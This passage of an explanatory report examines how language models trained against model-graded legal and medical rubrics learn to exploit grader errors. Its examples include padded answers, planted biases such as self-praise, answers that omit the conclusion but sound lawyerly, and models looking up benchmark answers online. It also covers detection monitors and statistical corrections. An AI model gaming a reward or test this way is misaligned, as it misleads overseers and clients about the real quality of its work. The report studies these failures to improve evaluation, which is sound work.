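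Errors in legal grading are often ones that a model can learn to trigger. The graders in the Korean LEGIT study, for example, repeatedly accepted legal concepts that were only similar to the right one. Two graders with the same kappa against lawyers could therefore affect training very differently if one makes more of these errors. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) also warns that overall error rates are a poor predictor of how training will go.

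### Goodhart's law and the over-optimisation curve

Goodhart's law states the general idea that "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." It is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote about British monetary policy in 1975. Keith Hoskin gave the law its modern form in 1996.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the effect in language models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They studied reward models, which score an answer by predicting how much people will like it. Asking people to judge every answer would have cost too much, so the researchers used a large reward model in place of human judges and treated its scores as the true quality, or "gold" score. They trained smaller reward models to imitate the large one, then optimised a language model against one of the smaller models and tracked the scores from both reward models.

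The small model's score kept rising. The gold score rose at first, reached a peak and then fell. Gao and colleagues described this curve in terms of d, a measure of how far the language model had moved from its starting point (the square root of a statistical distance called KL divergence):

- Reinforcement learning: gold score = d(α − β log d)
- Choosing the best of n answers: gold score = d(α − βd)

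Here α describes the early gains and β the later losses, and the gold score starts at zero. In the second formula, the gold score peaks at d = α/2β and returns to zero at d = α/β, so going twice as far as the best stopping point loses the whole gain. In the first, the gain is lost at about 2.7 times the best distance. Developers who see only the small model's score can't tell when they have passed the peak.

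Random error in the score doesn't explain the fall. Suppose a score is the true quality plus independent noise, and both follow a bell curve. Then

expected gain in quality = gain in score × V(quality) / (V(quality) + V(noise))

where V is again the variance. If the two variances are equal, half of the gain in score is real. The gain is smaller than it looks, but it never turns into a loss. Gao and colleagues attribute the loss mainly to answers unlike any that the small reward model had learned from. If longer answers were always better in its training data, for instance, it might go on rewarding length long after the extra text has stopped being useful.

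Larger reward models were harder to exploit, while using a larger language model hardly changed the gap between the two scores. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same type of curve also fits training methods that use no separate reward model. These results don't prove that a grader with a rubric behaves the same way. A rubric gives the grader much more specific instructions, which might make the grader harder to exploit.

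### Medicine and science: a weak grader and an incomplete rubric

The most detailed test with rubrics comes from the AI data company Scale AI. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, several of whom had also worked on PRBench, trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, on medical and scientific questions. They wanted to separate the grader's errors from gaps in the rubric, which can lead even a perfect grader to reward worse answers.

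For each field, the team trained one copy of the model with GPT-4o-mini as the grader and another with GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three stronger models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) used the same rubrics to check the answers but had no influence on training. On answers written before training, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of scientific ones. GPT-OSS-120B agreed on 92% in both fields.

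Every 25 training steps, the team looked at the criteria that the training grader had begun to pass since the previous check. The exploitation rate is the weighted share of these that all three panel members rejected:

| Grader used in training | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

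By the end of the medical run with GPT-4o-mini as grader, the panel judged almost two thirds of the newly credited improvements to be false. The panel's score rose from 0.25 to 0.38 in the first 250 steps, then levelled off and was 0.36 at step 450. GPT-4o-mini's score kept rising, so it gave no reason to stop training. Exploitation increased by about the same amount when the trained model had 14 or 32 billion parameters instead of 7 billion.

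Scores on HealthBench, whose rubrics doctors wrote, followed a similar pattern. The model trained with the weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, rose from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then slipped to 0.277 by step 450, losing about a fifth of its gain but staying above its starting score. The model trained with GPT-OSS-120B reached 0.319 and stayed close to it. But HealthBench also uses rubrics and a model grader, so it can miss some of the same flaws that the training rubrics and graders miss.

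Mahmoud and colleagues used AI models to sort 53,447 wrongly credited criteria into three types. The café memo could produce all of them:

- **Part of a criterion counts as the whole (36%).** The memo mentions written notice but not the 30 days, and the grader passes the criterion that requires both.
- **Something implied counts as stated (35%).** The grader reads "could take issue" as a warning about breach.
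- **Something related counts as the exact point (29%).** The memo discusses how important notice is, and the grader gives it credit for clause 14.

GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these errors as GPT-OSS-120B, but the mix of error types was nearly the same. A better grader seems to make fewer errors of the same types. This is a warning for legal rubrics, because lawyers often put several conditions into one criterion and care about the exact wording of a rule.

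The team also found a warning sign that can be measured without a panel. They had the model write answers while it could see the rubric, then measured how much the probability it assigned to those answers fell when the rubric was removed. This drop shrinks as the model learns to write such answers without the rubric. In all four runs, it was smallest within 100 steps of when the panel's score peaked.

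#### Better by the rubric, worse without it

The strong grader avoided most of the false credit, but that did not make the trained model better overall. On 500 questions, Mahmoud and colleagues compared the original model with the medical model trained with GPT-OSS-120B as the grader. The three panel models preferred the trained model on 85.8% of the questions when they had the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they did not.

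Their ratings without the rubric, from 1 to 7, show what had changed:

| | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall quality | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The rubrics probably explain much of this. Criteria that reward an answer for including something carried 90% of the weight, while criteria about avoiding errors or unwanted content carried 9%. During training, the share of inclusion criteria met rose from 28% to 43%, while the share of avoidance criteria met fell from 52% to 50%. The largest increase was for safety disclaimers, from 26% to 60%. The average answer grew from about 2,100 characters to 5,800.

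This result deserves some caution because no doctor compared the two models' answers and the team trained only one model in each setup. The instructions for grading without a rubric also weren't neutral, since they required graders to score a long answer with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate one. But model graders and lawyers often prefer longer answers, so a general preference for shorter answers is unlikely to explain the result.

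Length may also partly explain the lower rating for factual correctness. Answers that met more criteria made more claims and so contained more wrong ones, but the proportion of wrong claims was not higher. More wrong claims can still be worse for a client, since one piece of bad advice may be enough to harm them.

The same could easily happen in law. A longer café memo could meet more of the four criteria and also contain more bad advice that none of them covers. Whatever the cause, Muse Spark 1.3 had both a high criterion pass rate and frequent hallucinations on Harvey's tasks.

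Criteria that deduct points, like those in PRBench, should help with faults that the people who write them expect. Mahmoud and colleagues did not test whether giving such criteria more weight would have prevented the decline. They point out that it is much easier to list what an answer should contain than all the ways it can go wrong.

### Planting a bias and watching training find it

In an ordinary training run, several biases act at once, and nobody knows the true quality of the answers. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, got round this by adding a bias of their own. In their test environment, CHERRL, the reward is

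reward = rubric score + 0.5 × b

where b is 1 if the answer has a chosen feature and 0 if it doesn't. One model grader gives the rubric score, and another looks for the feature. The rubric score alone serves as the measure of quality, so the researchers can see when the two start to separate.

They planted four features: certain words, friendly phrases such as good wishes, a fixed format and praise for the answer itself. They then trained Qwen3-4B, another small open model, with each feature on two sets of tasks. Training exploited the bias in six of the eight runs. The table shows the step at which this began, meaning that the bonus had clearly raised the reward and the feature had become common in the highest-scoring answers:

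| Planted feature | General instructions | Medical conversations (HealthBench) |
|---|---|---|
| Certain words | 116 | 91 |
| Friendly phrases | Not exploited | 68 |
| Fixed format | 301 | Not exploited |
| Self-praise | 478 | 460 |

Wang and colleagues looked at the first 60 steps, before any exploitation, to find out why its timing varied so much. Friendly phrases on the medical tasks were about as common in good answers as in bad ones, and training exploited them first. The odds of self-praise appearing in a good answer were only a little over half those for a bad one, and training exploited it last. One explanation is that ordinary improvement spreads whatever tends to appear in good answers, which gives the bias more chances to be rewarded. If so, a legal grader's bias toward citations or tidy headings would be especially easy to exploit, because good legal writing has plenty of both.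 Six runs are too few to establish this pattern, though they do suggest it.

The difficulty of producing a feature mattered too. Qwen3-4B produced the fixed format 66% of the time when simply prompted for it, compared with 95–100% for the other features. The format also spread more slowly once training had begun to exploit it.

Exploiting a planted bias reduced the benefit of training and sometimes left the model worse than before. The original model scored 42.8 on HealthBench, and training without a planted bias raised this to 47.4. The score was 44.4 after training with a bias towards certain words, 43.2 with a bias towards friendly phrases, and 36.1 with a bias towards self-praise. On a benchmark for following instructions, all three models trained with an exploited bias scored below the original model.

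A different benchmark might not have revealed the damage. On Arena-Hard, a general test in which a model grader compares pairs of answers, the model that had learned self-praise from the general instructions scored 10.5, while the version trained without a planted bias scored 8.5. Wang and colleagues suspect that the benchmark's grader was also biased toward the features that training had exploited. Testing a legal model with a second model grader is therefore a weak safeguard if both graders have the same bias.

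The records of a training run may contain better evidence. Wang and colleagues built an AI agent that compared answers from different stages of training, given the overall reward but not the separate rubric score. It detected the exploitation in all six runs, and its estimate of the timing was off by 20 steps on average. Two simpler monitors, which evaluated each stage separately, missed the exploitation in three runs.

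The planted biases were probably much stronger than most natural ones. CHERRL counted an answer as successful if its rubric score was above 0.5, and the bonus alone was 0.5. A bonus of 0.3 gave broadly the same pattern. CHERRL shows clearly how training exploits a bias, but not how much damage the biases of an actual legal grader would do.

### A legal model rewarded for sounding like a lawyer

Sahoo and Shenk (2026), in *Better Call Reward*, ran a similar experiment in law with a far cruder reward. They trained Qwen3-8B on 16 yes-or-no tasks from LegalBench, such as whether a piece of evidence is hearsay. A short program calculated the reward from three counts:

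reward = 1.0 × citations + 0.7 × legal jargon + 0.3 × length

The program first put the three counts on a common scale and capped extreme values. It never checked whether the answer was right, or whether there was an answer at all. The researchers tested the model on 320 questions before and after training:

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, with missing answers counted as wrong | 0.500 | 0.072 |
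| Share of responses with a usable answer | 0.900 | 0.109 |
| Accuracy when the model answered | 0.556 | 0.657 |
| Average citations | 0.06 | 0.61 |
| Average legal terms | 0.09 | 1.08 |
| Average length in words | 107 | 193 |

Accuracy collapsed because most responses no longer contained an answer. The model may have remained just as good at the law, but it gave only about 35 usable answers after training, too few to tell.

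Sahoo and Shenk call this the "Saul Goodman effect", after the television lawyer, and argue that avoiding an answer is the best strategy under such a reward. But their proof assumes that a response can have the same citations, jargon and length with or without an answer. The two versions would then earn the same reward, so the reward would not favor leaving the answer out.

A simpler explanation is that a length limit may have cut off the answers. Responses could not exceed 256 tokens (words or parts of words), and the model had instructions to put its answer at the end. The reward kept rising with length up to about 308 words, which is more than would fit, and by the end of training responses filled all 256 tokens. The researchers acknowledge this and suggest repeating the test with a higher limit. They also trained only one model, with a single set of weights.

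On a smaller set of test questions, the researchers' software found 12 case names in the trained model's responses, and all 12 passed an automatic check of their form. The check only required each party's name to have at least three letters, so passing it was no evidence that a case existed. Five of the 12 were "Boxx v. Long", which the researchers suspect the model had memorised as a pattern.

The experiment that produced the fall from 0.500 to 0.072 didn't use a model grader, so the fall can't be used to estimate what would happen with one. Almost any grader with a criterion such as "concludes that the statement is hearsay" would fail a response without a conclusion. The experiment's reward was also unrelated to legal quality at the start, whereas a rubric written by lawyers is usually strongly related to it. Training on such a rubric is more likely to produce what Mahmoud and colleagues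 found, which was real gains at first and then a growing share of false ones.

The experiment does show how easily a legal model can learn to produce the outward signs of expertise when training rewards them. A model grader may also respond to these signs even if they aren't in its rubric, as GPT-4o may have done in the Polish exam study.

*HARVE* (2026) offers a more direct test for this weakness in reward models. Two New York attorneys wrote or revised sound answers to legal questions, and GPT-5-mini then rewrote each one to contain a single type of fault. The faulty versions kept the structure and tone of the originals and were only about 1% longer on average, so a reward model can't tell them apart by length. If a reward model scores a faulty version above the original, training against that model would reward the fault.

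## Legal models tuned on model-graded scores

Legal AI companies now train full-size systems against model-graded rubrics. In Sequoia Capital's *Building Frontier AI at the Application Layer*, a speaker from Harvey says, "once you've built the benchmark, you have something to train models against." Harvey has done this repeatedly with its Legal Agent Benchmark. The best-documented result is a legal model called Tenet. Kimi, which developed the underlying model, says Harvey introduced Tenet on 20 August 2026.

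### How Harvey trained Tenet

Tenet started as Kimi K3, a general-purpose Chinese model whose weights anyone can download. Harvey and the training company Fireworks AI then trained it on about 1,750 tasks structured like those in the benchmark, according to Harvey's *Tenet Research Preview*. Each task had a request of about 50 words from a partner, a folder of client documents and an expert rubric with 50 criteria on average.

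Training followed the same outline as GRPO, with eight attempts at each task. Harvey used a variant called GSPO, which weighs each answer as a whole instead of word by word. The reward combined several things:

- the share of criteria the attempt satisfied
- the number of underlying legal issues it solved
- a bonus for satisfying every criterion, which matches the benchmark's all-pass rule
- a small preference for shorter documents within each group of eight
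- a preference for attempts that did equally well with less computation

Harvey doesn't give the weights.

When the scores in a group were almost tied, the grader marked the group again. A single mistake distorts training most when scores are this close, as the café memos showed. A second marking will often remove a random mistake, but not a consistent one, such as always accepting "could take issue" as a warning about breach.

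The preference for short documents should discourage the padding that Mahmoud and colleagues saw in their medical model. Harvey reports that costs stayed stable, but not how long Tenet's documents became.

Harvey chose Kimi 2.6 as the grader for its quality and efficiency after comparing candidates with larger models, and mentions no check against lawyers. Using a grader from the same family as the trained model is less of a problem here than on a leaderboard, because all eight attempts come from one model and a bonus they all receive cancels out when the formula subtracts the group's average. But if both Kimi models misread a type of clause in the same way, training will reinforce the misreading.

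### What improved

| Benchmark | How it marks answers | Change from Kimi K3 to Tenet |
|---|---|---|
| Legal Agent Benchmark, held-out tasks | Model grader with rubrics | All-pass rate up from 10.8% to 19.7% |
| Contracts extension, 50 held-out tasks | Model grader with rubrics | All-pass rate up 2 points |
| APEX-Agents, corporate law | Model grader | Substantial gain |
| Redline Bench, contract negotiation | Rubrics written by attorneys | Substantial gain |
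| PRBench, hard subset | Model grader with rubrics | 36.0% to 36.8%, not significant |
| LegalBench, CUAD and MAUD | Answer keys | Little change |

Plushcap's *Post-training Kimi K3 with Harvey for long-horizon legal work*, a summary of Fireworks AI's account, gives the exact all-pass rates. They work out to about 24 passes for Tenet and 13 for Kimi K3 on the 120 held-out tasks. Tenet's rate is almost double, but the 8.9-point gap is only just larger than the roughly 8.4 points at which chance becomes an unlikely explanation for a difference between two systems on this benchmark.

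The two scores also come from different setups. Harvey ran Tenet in the public harness (the software that gives a model its files, tools and instructions), with an added tool for declaring the work finished. Harvey took Kimi K3's score from Vals AI, which uses its own infrastructure and slightly different grading instructions. Harvey says Vals AI's scores track its internal method fairly closely, but some of the nine points could still come from the difference in setup.

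The contracts result is much weaker. A gain of two percentage points on 50 tasks is one task, and since Harvey also describes the gain as 20%, the number of passes must have risen from five to six. This may be state-of-the-art performance, as Harvey says, but one extra pass is hardly evidence that training helped with contracts.

### Training or harness?

APEX-Agents, from the data company Mercor, tests models on long assignments in simulated workplaces. Harvey ran Tenet on the corporate-law tasks in its own harness, which lets the model work on the files directly through a command line. For every other model, Harvey used the scores Mercor published from a different harness.

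Harvey's harness alone raised Kimi K3's score from 58.8% to 67.5%, so the effect of training is Tenet's score minus 67.5, not minus 58.8. If Tenet had scored 72%, for example, 8.7 of the 13.2 points gained would come from the harness and 4.5 from training.

The same harness raised Claude Fable 5's score by 7.7 points and lowered GPT-5.6 Sol's by 4.2, so no fixed correction would make the other models' scores comparable. Each model has to be run in it separately. Redline Bench, from the legal company Crosby, gives a cleaner comparison because Harvey kept Crosby's standard harness and grading.

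A student project at Stanford compared the effects of the harness and of training on a much smaller model, Qwen3.5-9B, using Harvey's public tasks. With the plain harness, the model satisfied 40.3% of criteria on 188 test tasks. A harness designed for legal work, which made the model plan, cite sources and repair its drafts, raised this to 69.1% without training. Training the model with a rubric reward raised it to 67.5% in the plain harness. One grader, GPT-5.4-mini, supplied both the reward and the test scores, so part of the training gain could come from the model exploiting the grader. Neither approach got the model to satisfy every criterion on any task.

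The legal harness didn't suit every model either. GPT-5.5 satisfied 85.5% of criteria in the plain harness and only 75.6% in the legal one.

### Has Tenet become a better lawyer?

The best evidence that Tenet has improved at legal work is its improvement on APEX-Agents and Redline Bench. Tenet wasn't trained on either, and both differ from Harvey's benchmark in tasks and grading. A trick that works on Kimi 2.6 may not work on Gemini 3 Flash, which grades APEX-Agents.

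Tenet's flat result on PRBench also supports this case. PRBench uses a model grader with rubrics too, so Tenet's score should have risen if it had learned some general way to score higher with model graders. PRBench tasks require a written reply but no search through a folder of documents, so the pattern fits Harvey's explanation that training improved how the model carries out long assignments and left its legal knowledge about the same.

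The scores could still mislead in a narrower way. The benchmarks with clear gains all reward finished work that matches a rubric, and different model graders often make the same mistakes. Harvey attributes the gains on its own benchmark to more detailed answers and better citations. A law firm partner wants both, but extra figures and sources can also lead a lenient grader to pass work that should fail.

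The answer-key benchmarks can't settle this because they mostly test whether a model recognizes clauses and rules, which this training wasn't meant to improve. The older APEX benchmark can't settle it either. Mercor ran Tenet on 100 APEX tasks that Harvey never saw, which is a good safeguard, but Harvey lists APEX among the benchmarks where Tenet maintained its performance, not those where it made large gains.

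Tenet is probably better than Kimi K3 at long legal assignments, but it is unclear how much better its work would be for a client.

A blind comparison would settle whether Tenet's higher scores reflect something lawyers value. Without seeing the rubric, lawyers would read documents that Tenet and Kimi K3 had produced for the same new tasks in the same harness, choose the one they would rather use, and note any legal errors. If they preferred Tenet's work, the scores would reflect something they value. If they preferred Kimi K3's work while the rubrics favoured Tenet, Tenet would resemble the medical model that graders preferred with the rubric and rejected without it. With 200 independent comparisons, there would be about an 80% chance of detecting a true preference of 60% as statistically significant.

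There seems to be no published comparison of this kind, though Harvey certainly knows how to run one. Harvey's *How We Use ELO Scores to Build Better Legal AI* describes having lawyers choose between the outputs of two AI systems, and estimates from their choices that they prefer Harvey's Assistant, a different product, to generic models more than 70% of the time.

### One grader for training and testing

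*Training a Legal Agent With Applied Compute* reports that Harvey and its partner trained GLM-5.1, another open Chinese model, on the Legal Agent Benchmark. On 180 test tasks, the criterion pass rate rose from 85.3% to 91.3% and the all-pass rate from 5.9% to 12.6%. Harvey draws a stronger conclusion, that the improvements "reflect real legal competence".

GPT-5 Mini was the grader in both training and the final test. Mahmoud and colleagues found that, in this arrangement, the training grader's score kept rising after the score from a stronger panel had stopped rising. A second grader that was not used in training would have made the result much more convincing.

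The team checked GPT-5 Mini beforehand, but against other models. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 agreed on more than 95% of some 2,500 criteria, and GPT-5 Mini gave the same verdict as they did on over 97% of those. The 97% figure excludes the criteria on which the two large models disagreed, which are probably the hardest to judge.

Harvey's analysis of what changed is still useful. The test had about 10,000 criteria, so the net gain was about 600 criteria. Harvey links 243 newly passed criteria to more exact figures (the original model would round 1.9 to 2), 185 to always producing an output file, and 70 to inventing fewer facts. In one task, the original model struggled to build its Word document and scored 6%, while the trained model produced a proper memo and scored 80%.

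These improvements are real, and a client would notice a missing memo. But saving a file in the right folder isn't legal competence, and copying a number correctly is only a small part of it. Of the three, grounding is closest to what a supervising lawyer worries about, and it improved the least.

### A reward tied to real sentences

Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) gave a model grader a much smaller role in *Multi-Source Retrieval and Reasoning for Legal Sentencing Prediction*. They trained Qwen3-8B to predict prison terms in Chinese criminal cases. The model reads the facts, lists the factors that matter for the sentence, looks up statutes and local guidelines, and then gives a term. In one case, a man had cheated a timber buyer out of 50,000 yuan. The national statute sets a higher sentencing range for "huge" amounts without defining them, so the model had to find the guideline for Hunan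 province, which treats 50,000 yuan as huge. It then took the man's confession and the victim's forgiveness into account and predicted three years, the same term the court had given.

The reward was

R = 0.8 × O + 0.2 × P

where O is 1 if the predicted term falls in the same band as the real sentence and 0 otherwise. P is a model grader's score for the list of factors, converted to a scale from 0 to 1.

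Three legal experts rated the factor lists for 200 cases. The grader, Qwen3-32B, had a correlation of 0.587 with their combined rating, and the correlation among the experts was 0.637. The team calls the grader reasonably aligned with expert judgement. The comparison slightly favours the grader, because a combined rating is less noisy than one person's and so easier to correlate with. If 0.637 is the average correlation between two experts, a fourth expert should have a correlation of about 0.73 with the combined rating of the other three.

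The grader's part of the reward seems to have helped anyway. The table shows accuracy on 1,698 cases from a separate dataset, at several points in training:

| Training step | With the grader's reward | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29.0% | 29.0% |
| 40 | 35.9% | 33.0% |
| 80 | 35.6% | 34.5% |
| 100 | 37.4% | 33.5% |
| 120 | 38.4% | 35.5% |
| 140 | 38.4% | 36.2% |

This is better evidence than a higher rubric score, because the test uses sentences that courts imposed and a model grader cannot inflate the result. However, the lead varies between one and four points, the checkpoints in each column appear to come from a single run, and the comparison stops at step 140, although the finished model reached 44.3%. The experts also did not check whether the lists of factors had improved.

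The weight of 0.2 also understates the grader's influence. The model wrote eight answers to each case, and the training formula uses only the differences between their rewards. If all eight predict the wrong band, or all eight predict the right one, O is the same for every answer and only the grader's scores differ. The formula then divides by the spread of the rewards, which cancels the 0.2, so the grader's scores alone determine what the model learns from that case.

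### Hill-climbing without training

Developers can also raise a score without changing the model's weights. They try several prompts, harness versions or checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training) and keep whichever scores highest. The Stanford students found their legal harness through about 200 rounds of automated search. Harvey and Applied Compute studied failures, then adjusted their harness to limit how much text a tool could return, repair faulty commands and remind the model to produce its documents.

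Such changes can be real improvements. Most of the models Harvey tested did better in the adjusted harness, which would be unlikely if the changes had only suited one model or one lucky run. But the winner's score tends to be too high, because picking the highest of many noisy scores favors those raised by luck.

Suppose a developer writes 20 prompts that are all equally good, and each gives the system a 10% chance of passing any task. On 120 tasks, the standard error is 2.7 points, so some prompts will score 7% and others 13%. The best of the 20 will score about 15% on average:

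| Equally good variants tried | Average score of the best one | True pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 5 | 13% | 10% |
| 20 | 15% | 10% |
| 100 | 17% | 10% |

The developer would see a five-point improvement over a typical prompt, more than half of Tenet's gain on the same number of tasks, even though nothing had improved. This false gain is smaller if the variants mostly pass and fail the same tasks, and larger if the test has fewer tasks. Fireworks AI, for example, used a 100-task sample of Harvey's benchmark to test a harness in which an open model does the work and a stronger model advises it. At a 10% pass rate, the standard error on 100 tasks is three points.

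The choice of measure can also determine which checkpoint a developer keeps. In the sentencing study, accuracy rose from 35.6% at step 80 to 38.4% at step 140, but macro F1, which gives rare sentence lengths as much weight as common ones, fell from 26.1 to 24.4. Chen and colleagues published both measures for every checkpoint in the comparison.

If the developer runs the winning prompt once on 120 tasks that played no part in the selection, the gain from luck disappears and the prompt's expected score is 10% again. A gain from a weakness in the grader remains. If one of the 20 prompts leads the model to add the empty "could take issue" remark to every memo, it will score higher on the first set of tasks and on any new set that the same grader marks. Held-out tasks, including the ones on which Tenet nearly doubled its score, therefore guard against lucky selection but not against weaknesses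 in the grader.

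## Ways to check and correct model-graded scores

To find a model grader's weaknesses, someone has to compare its marks with independent marks, which in law usually have to come from lawyers. Even a few lawyers' marks can help a great deal if the benchmark team carefully chooses which answers the lawyers read.

### Correcting the score with a sample graded by lawyers

Prediction-powered inference is a statistical method that combines a few expert marks with many from a model. Lawyers mark a random sample of the answers, and the model grader marks the same sample. The average gap between them is an estimate of the grader's bias, which the method subtracts from the grader's score on all the other answers:

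corrected score = grader's score on the rest − (grader's score on the sample − lawyers' score on the sample)

Suppose a model grader passes 78% of 1,000 answers from one system. On a further 100 random answers, the marks look like this:

| | Lawyers: pass | Lawyers: fail |
|---|---|---|
| Model grader: pass | 66 | 14 |
| Model grader: fail | 4 | 16 |

The grader passes 80 of the 100 and the lawyers pass 70, so the corrected pass rate is 0.78 − (0.80 − 0.70) = 68%. They disagree on 18% of the sample, and the standard error is

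√(0.78 × 0.22 / 1,000 + (0.18 − 0.10²) / 100) = 0.043

or 4.3 points. The 95% interval runs from 60% to 76%, which excludes the grader's own 78%. Without the correction, the standard error would be only 1.3 points, so the score would look precise while being about ten points too high. In all the real applications in *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023), intervals based on uncorrected predictions missed the true value.

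The method removes the bias but saves little expert time. The lawyers' 100 marks alone give a pass rate of 70% with a standard error of 4.6 points, and adding the model's grades reduces that error by only 0.3 points. The reduction is small because the estimate of the bias comes from the lawyers' sample and has a standard error of 4.1 points, however many answers the model grades.

A tuned version of the method gives the grader's marks less weight when they are less informative. In the example it gives 69% with a standard error of 3.9 points, about as precise as using 137 marks from lawyers alone. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) prove in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that no unbiased method can do better with pass/fail marks and random sampling. If ρ is the correlation between the grader's marks and the experts', adding the grader's marks improves precision by at most as much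 as multiplying the number of expert marks by 1 / (1 − ρ²). Here ρ is 0.55, so the limit is 1.4 times as many marks. A correlation of 0.9 would raise it to 5.3.

The limit is at most two whenever the grader agrees with the experts no more often than the tested system is right. This is a problem with strong systems. If a system truly satisfies 96% of criteria and the grader agrees with lawyers on 95%, the grader makes more mistakes than the system does. Dorner and colleagues note that larger savings are possible when grading is much easier than doing the task, and a good rubric should make it so. One example is the fire-safety grader. Its correlation with the human graders, calculated from the marks that Chae and colleagues published, is 0.76, which would make each human mark worth up to 2.3.

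Another way to correct a score is to estimate the grader's sensitivity and specificity from the sample and solve the earlier formula for the true pass rate. In the example this gives 66%, but the standard error is almost 8 points, far worse than ignoring the grader. The calculation divides by sensitivity + specificity − 1, which is only 0.48 here, so it more than doubles any noise. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, prove that prediction-powered inference has a smaller error than this method in large samples.

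Neither correction can detect bad advice that no criterion covers. For both, the sample size is the number of answers, not the number of criteria. If a lawyer marks 60 criteria in one memo, those marks aren't independent, because a single misunderstanding can affect many of them.

### Graders from several developers

A panel of graders from different companies dilutes the quirks of each one, including any preference for its own answers, and costs only a few more model calls. But the models often get the same cases wrong. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge 1,000 pairs of sentences, deciding whether one follows from the other, contradicts it or does neither. The standard was the majority view of 100 people. If φ is the average correlation between two models' errors, a panel of k models is worth

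k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ)

independent votes. With k = 9 and φ = 0.39, that is 2.2 votes, and no number of additional models with the same correlation would bring it above 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of the pairs, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. Even when the panel was unanimous, it was right only 91% of the time.

The panel was barely better than its best member on this dataset and worse on two others. That comparison is a little unfair to the panel, because identifying the best member requires human marks. Some of the "errors" may also be defensible readings of ambiguous sentences. In *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of product labelling, a panel of 21 grader configurations beat every member, although it was worth only about 2.6 independent votes. Errors in that study correlated at 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families. At 0.34, three graders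 from different families are worth 1.8 independent votes and nine are worth 2.4, so most of the benefit comes from the first few.

Better models may not solve this. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* and found that the more accurate ones shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies. None of these studies used legal answers, but a similar problem appeared in the Korean LEGIT study, where two OpenAI models used as graders were both far too lenient on the same issues.

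### Sending disagreements to lawyers

Disagreements between model graders can show which scores lawyers should review. LegalBenchmarks.ai, a project founded by the lawyer Anna Guo, used this method in a test of contract drafting. According to Label Studio's *How Legalbenchmarks.ai Built a Domain-Specific AI Benchmark*, two model graders marked every draft, and legal experts decided the result whenever the two disagreed and also did spot checks. Label Studio supplied the software, so it has an interest in making the workflow look successful, but the division of labour is sensible.

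Having lawyers review only the drafts on which two graders disagree misses the errors that both graders make. Suppose each grader is wrong about 10% of drafts and their errors have a correlation of 0.34. They disagree on 12% of drafts and are both wrong on 4%. If the lawyers always decide correctly, reading that 12% lowers the error rate from 10% to 4%. If the graders' errors were independent, the rate would fall to 1%. The remaining errors matter when scores are close. In the LegalBenchmarks.ai study, the best AI tool produced a reliable draft 73.3% of the time and the best lawyer 70%, so one wrong mark in 30 drafts could erase the lead.

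Lawyers can find some of these hidden errors by also marking a random sample of the drafts on which the graders agree. The team can then estimate the true pass rate by weighting the results for agreed and disputed drafts by the size of each group. Marking only the disputed drafts would not be enough, because they are unusually hard and most prediction-powered methods assume that earlier marks don't affect which cases are chosen. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) describes newer versions of these methods that relax this assumption.

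The experts at LegalBenchmarks.ai saw the task and both graders' reasoning. Nagl cites evidence that second readers move towards a grade they have already seen, so it would be safer for lawyers to decide first and read the graders' reasons afterwards. Escalation can also require a lot of human grading. Nagl mentions a calculus exam in which people had to grade about 70% of items before the results were as accurate as human grading.

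Passing uncertain cases to a second model is much cheaper but adds little accuracy. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, it raised accuracy by at most 2.7 points over the best single grader, because the second model mostly repeated the first one's mistakes.

### Separate graders and hidden tasks

Developers who train a system against one grader should test it with another. If the training grader's score rises by 12 points and the other grader's by 4, much of the gain probably comes from exploiting the first grader. This check is inexpensive, but it misses any weakness both graders share, so the graders should come from different model families and preferably use different instructions.

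The risk also exists when developers adjust only the prompts. Nagl reports that prompts tuned against a strict grader on LEXam overfit to that grader's preferences, while prompts tuned against a lenient grader transferred better to other graders.

Keeping tasks and rubrics private prevents a simpler kind of cheating. NIST, the US standards agency, describes how the company Scale AI caught models looking up benchmark answers online. The models' performance fell by about 15% when Scale AI blocked the website that hosted many of the benchmarks. A developer with access to a rubric can also train a system to mention every point in it, whether or not the system can find those points in a new file.

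Secrecy makes it harder for outsiders to find faults such as the 17 impossible criteria in Harvey's private tasks. A benchmark team can reduce this problem by replacing some tasks each year and publishing the old ones with their rubrics. The team should also validate the grader on tasks that were not used to write the grading prompt.

### Planting legal errors

A planted-error test, such as changing "19 days" to "31 days" in the café memo, takes lawyers far less time than marking a large sample.

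Early results were poor. *Finding Blind Spots in Evaluator LLMs with Interpretable Checklists* (Doddapaneni, Khan and colleagues, 2024) tested five models on 2,400 deliberately damaged answers, and on average the models missed the damage more than half the time. Small models can still do badly. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a 7-billion-parameter grader marked pairs of answers, one written to satisfy a criterion and the other to violate it. It ranked only 37.7% of pairs correctly and reversed 17.8%.

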